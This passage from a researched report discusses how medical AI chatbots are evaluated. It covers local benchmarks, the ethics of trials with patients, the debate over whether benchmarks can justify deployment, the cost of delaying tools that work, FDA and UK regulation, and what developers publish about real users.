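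Local benchmarks are another partial answer. Endless Health and The Agency Fund, which support health organisations that use AI, are giving ten of them $20,000 each to build benchmarks from their own services' data in 120 days. The ten include Penda and groups working in India, South Africa and Kyrgyzstan. The organisers accept that the benchmarks measure only how the model performs, and that studying how people use a product takes more money and other skills. A benchmark built this way can reveal that a model misreads local abbreviations or recommends a drug nobody stocks, but not whether nurses act on good advice.

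### Letting people act on untested advice

No ethics committee should let someone with chest pain follow a chatbot's advice just to find out whether it is right. Researchers have therefore used written cases, as in Oxford, or put a professional between the AI and the patient. In Kano, a physician examined every patient afterwards, and in Boston a physician watched every chat live.

As a precaution, the Kenyan officers made all the decisions themselves, and the team excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival. The team also reported deaths and other serious events within 48 hours to an independent safety board, which reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

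Each safeguard makes a test less like ordinary use, and trials often have to leave out the patients who most need good advice. Benchmarks have an advantage here. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Microsoft researchers tested the chatbots with messages generated for the study, so nobody in a crisis had to depend on the answers.

In a University of Oxford (2026) press release, the Oxford team said that chatbots, like new medicines, should go through real-world tests before deployment. But patients usually can't get a new medicine until its trials are over, whereas millions of people already ask chatbots about their symptoms without a physician's supervision. A supervised trial that recruits these people exposes them to less risk than they already accept at home. The strongest ethical objection is therefore to trials that encourage people to rely on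 a chatbot when they would otherwise have called a doctor.

### Choosing models and justifying their use

In *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue for using benchmarks to develop methods and pick out promising models, but never to justify deployment. They want deployment decisions to rest on other evidence, such as prospective studies, in which researchers plan their measurements in advance and then follow a system in use. They also want policies that reward developers for producing clinical evidence.

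An earlier version of the paper's abstract said that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness", but the later one makes the stronger claim that they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The stronger claim is right if "establish" means settling the question without other evidence, because no benchmark includes what the patient does next. Benchmarks still provide some information, since MedQA ranked five systems in the same order as physicians did in the NYU study.

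Zhang and colleagues also note that some models with modest benchmark scores have helped patients. This is a problem for their proposal, because a developer who kept only the top-scoring models would have discarded them. Benchmarks are safer for rejecting models that lack basic knowledge than for finding the one that will help patients most.

Others defend benchmarks because they cost less. Garcia and colleagues, the FDA scientists, write that evaluation has to be practical and scalable to keep up with the design of new products. They consider expert review too slow and expensive for large numbers of tools. Trials with patients cost far more than expert review. Raman and colleagues value benchmarks as a stable target that lets researchers work quickly and measure progress consistently.

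Garcia and colleagues recommend combining benchmarks with expert review and with LLM graders under human supervision. Neither group says that benchmarks are the only affordable way to track changing models. That claim is wrong for studies of people's decisions about written cases, since any company that can train a leading LLM can afford a few thousand pounds in participants' fees. It is much more convincing for studies of patients' health, because nobody will run a trial with 36,000 patients for every new release.

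Zhang and colleagues would use benchmarks early, as a filter, while Chowdhury and Kumar argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that benchmarks belong later in a product's development, once its makers know what to measure. Chowdhury founded a company that builds such evaluations. Both views can be right about different benchmarks. A developer can run MedQA on the first day, but would probably not think to test whether a chatbot asks how suddenly a headache began until someone had seen a user leave out that detail.

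### The cost of waiting

If a tool works, patients go without its benefits while it is being tested. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include makers of medical devices and AI models, warned the FDA that rules "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay access to beneficial tools. Its members have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Someone who can't see a doctor may have no better source of advice than a chatbot.

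Delaying a tool harms patients only if the tool works. The Kenyan trial's best estimate was 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with Penda's tool. If clinics with 100,000 patients a year delayed a similar tool for a year, that estimate implies 500 extra failures. The trial's range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more, so the delay could also cause 1,300 failures or prevent 100. On those figures, waiting for certainty looks like a poor choice for Penda. In the Oxford study, the control group did at least as well without a chatbot, so there is no sign that a delay would have harmed those users.

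The argument from delay is therefore strongest for tools that already have some evidence from tests with people, and weak for those with only exam scores. Greater access also isn't enough if the care is poor. According to research that Agweyu and colleagues cite, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached a health service. A health service that is short of time can collect evidence while it introduces a tool, by starting with randomly chosen clinics.

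### Rules for chatbots that advise patients

US law treats software as a medical device if it is meant for diagnosing or treating disease, with some exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes one for software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on this exception in January 2026, but it announced nothing new about health chatbots or symptom checkers, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

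In practice, a company can offer the public a chatbot for health questions without FDA review. *AI in Medicine*, an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law, calls ChatGPT Health "an unregulated chatbot" and argues that leaving it unregulated does harm, because chatbots can wrongly reassure people who are ill.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, notes that the agency's paper is not even draft guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA's paper suggests rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports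 that functions for patients might need stricter controls than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors.

The paper also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of physicians. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes its two parts as benchmarking outside the clinic and then clinical confirmation. Doctors' exam results likewise count partly because doctors have also practised under supervision. If clinical confirmation required only that a panel of experts rate the chatbot's replies, the assessment would miss the failures seen in the Oxford study. The FDA is also considering whether manufacturers should monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, since a supplier's update could make earlier tests out of date.

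*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments but had yet to develop its policy. Meanwhile, the FDA is running a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that companies in the pilot can collect data from real use without the authorisation they would normally need before marketing a device. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice. A pilot like this could produce evidence sooner, but without a comparison group it can't show how patients would have done without the product.

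In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also looks at the purpose a company claims for its software. It wrote in a 2023 blog post that general-purpose LLMs were unlikely to count as medical devices if their developers made no medical claims, but that models developed or adapted for medical purposes probably would. The weakness of this approach is that people ask general-purpose chatbots about chest pain whatever the developer claims. Kenya's regulator decided that Penda's tool was outside its remit.

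### What developers publish about real users

Some developers publish tests with real users even though no regulator requires it. Google has published the most, including its studies of Fitbit users and of patients at the Boston clinic. OpenAI funded the first Penda study. But when researchers found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies, OpenAI responded by rerunning their cases without recruiting anyone. Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team as saying that the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases when it was free to answer naturally. That is relevant to the dispute about format, but the rerun did not test whether patients would have answered the model's questions.

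Companies that sell to clinics can draw on much larger samples. Knowtex, whose software drafts clinical notes, reports in *KnowBench* (2026) that it measured how much clinicians edited its drafts from more than a million visits, and it gives its product a score of 97.99% for effort saved. The score comes from real users, but it measures their editing and not their patients' health.

No developer seems to have published a trial comparing the decisions of people who use its public chatbot with those of people who have no chatbot. Google's Fitbit study had more than ten times as many participants as the Oxford trial, but it had no such comparison group.
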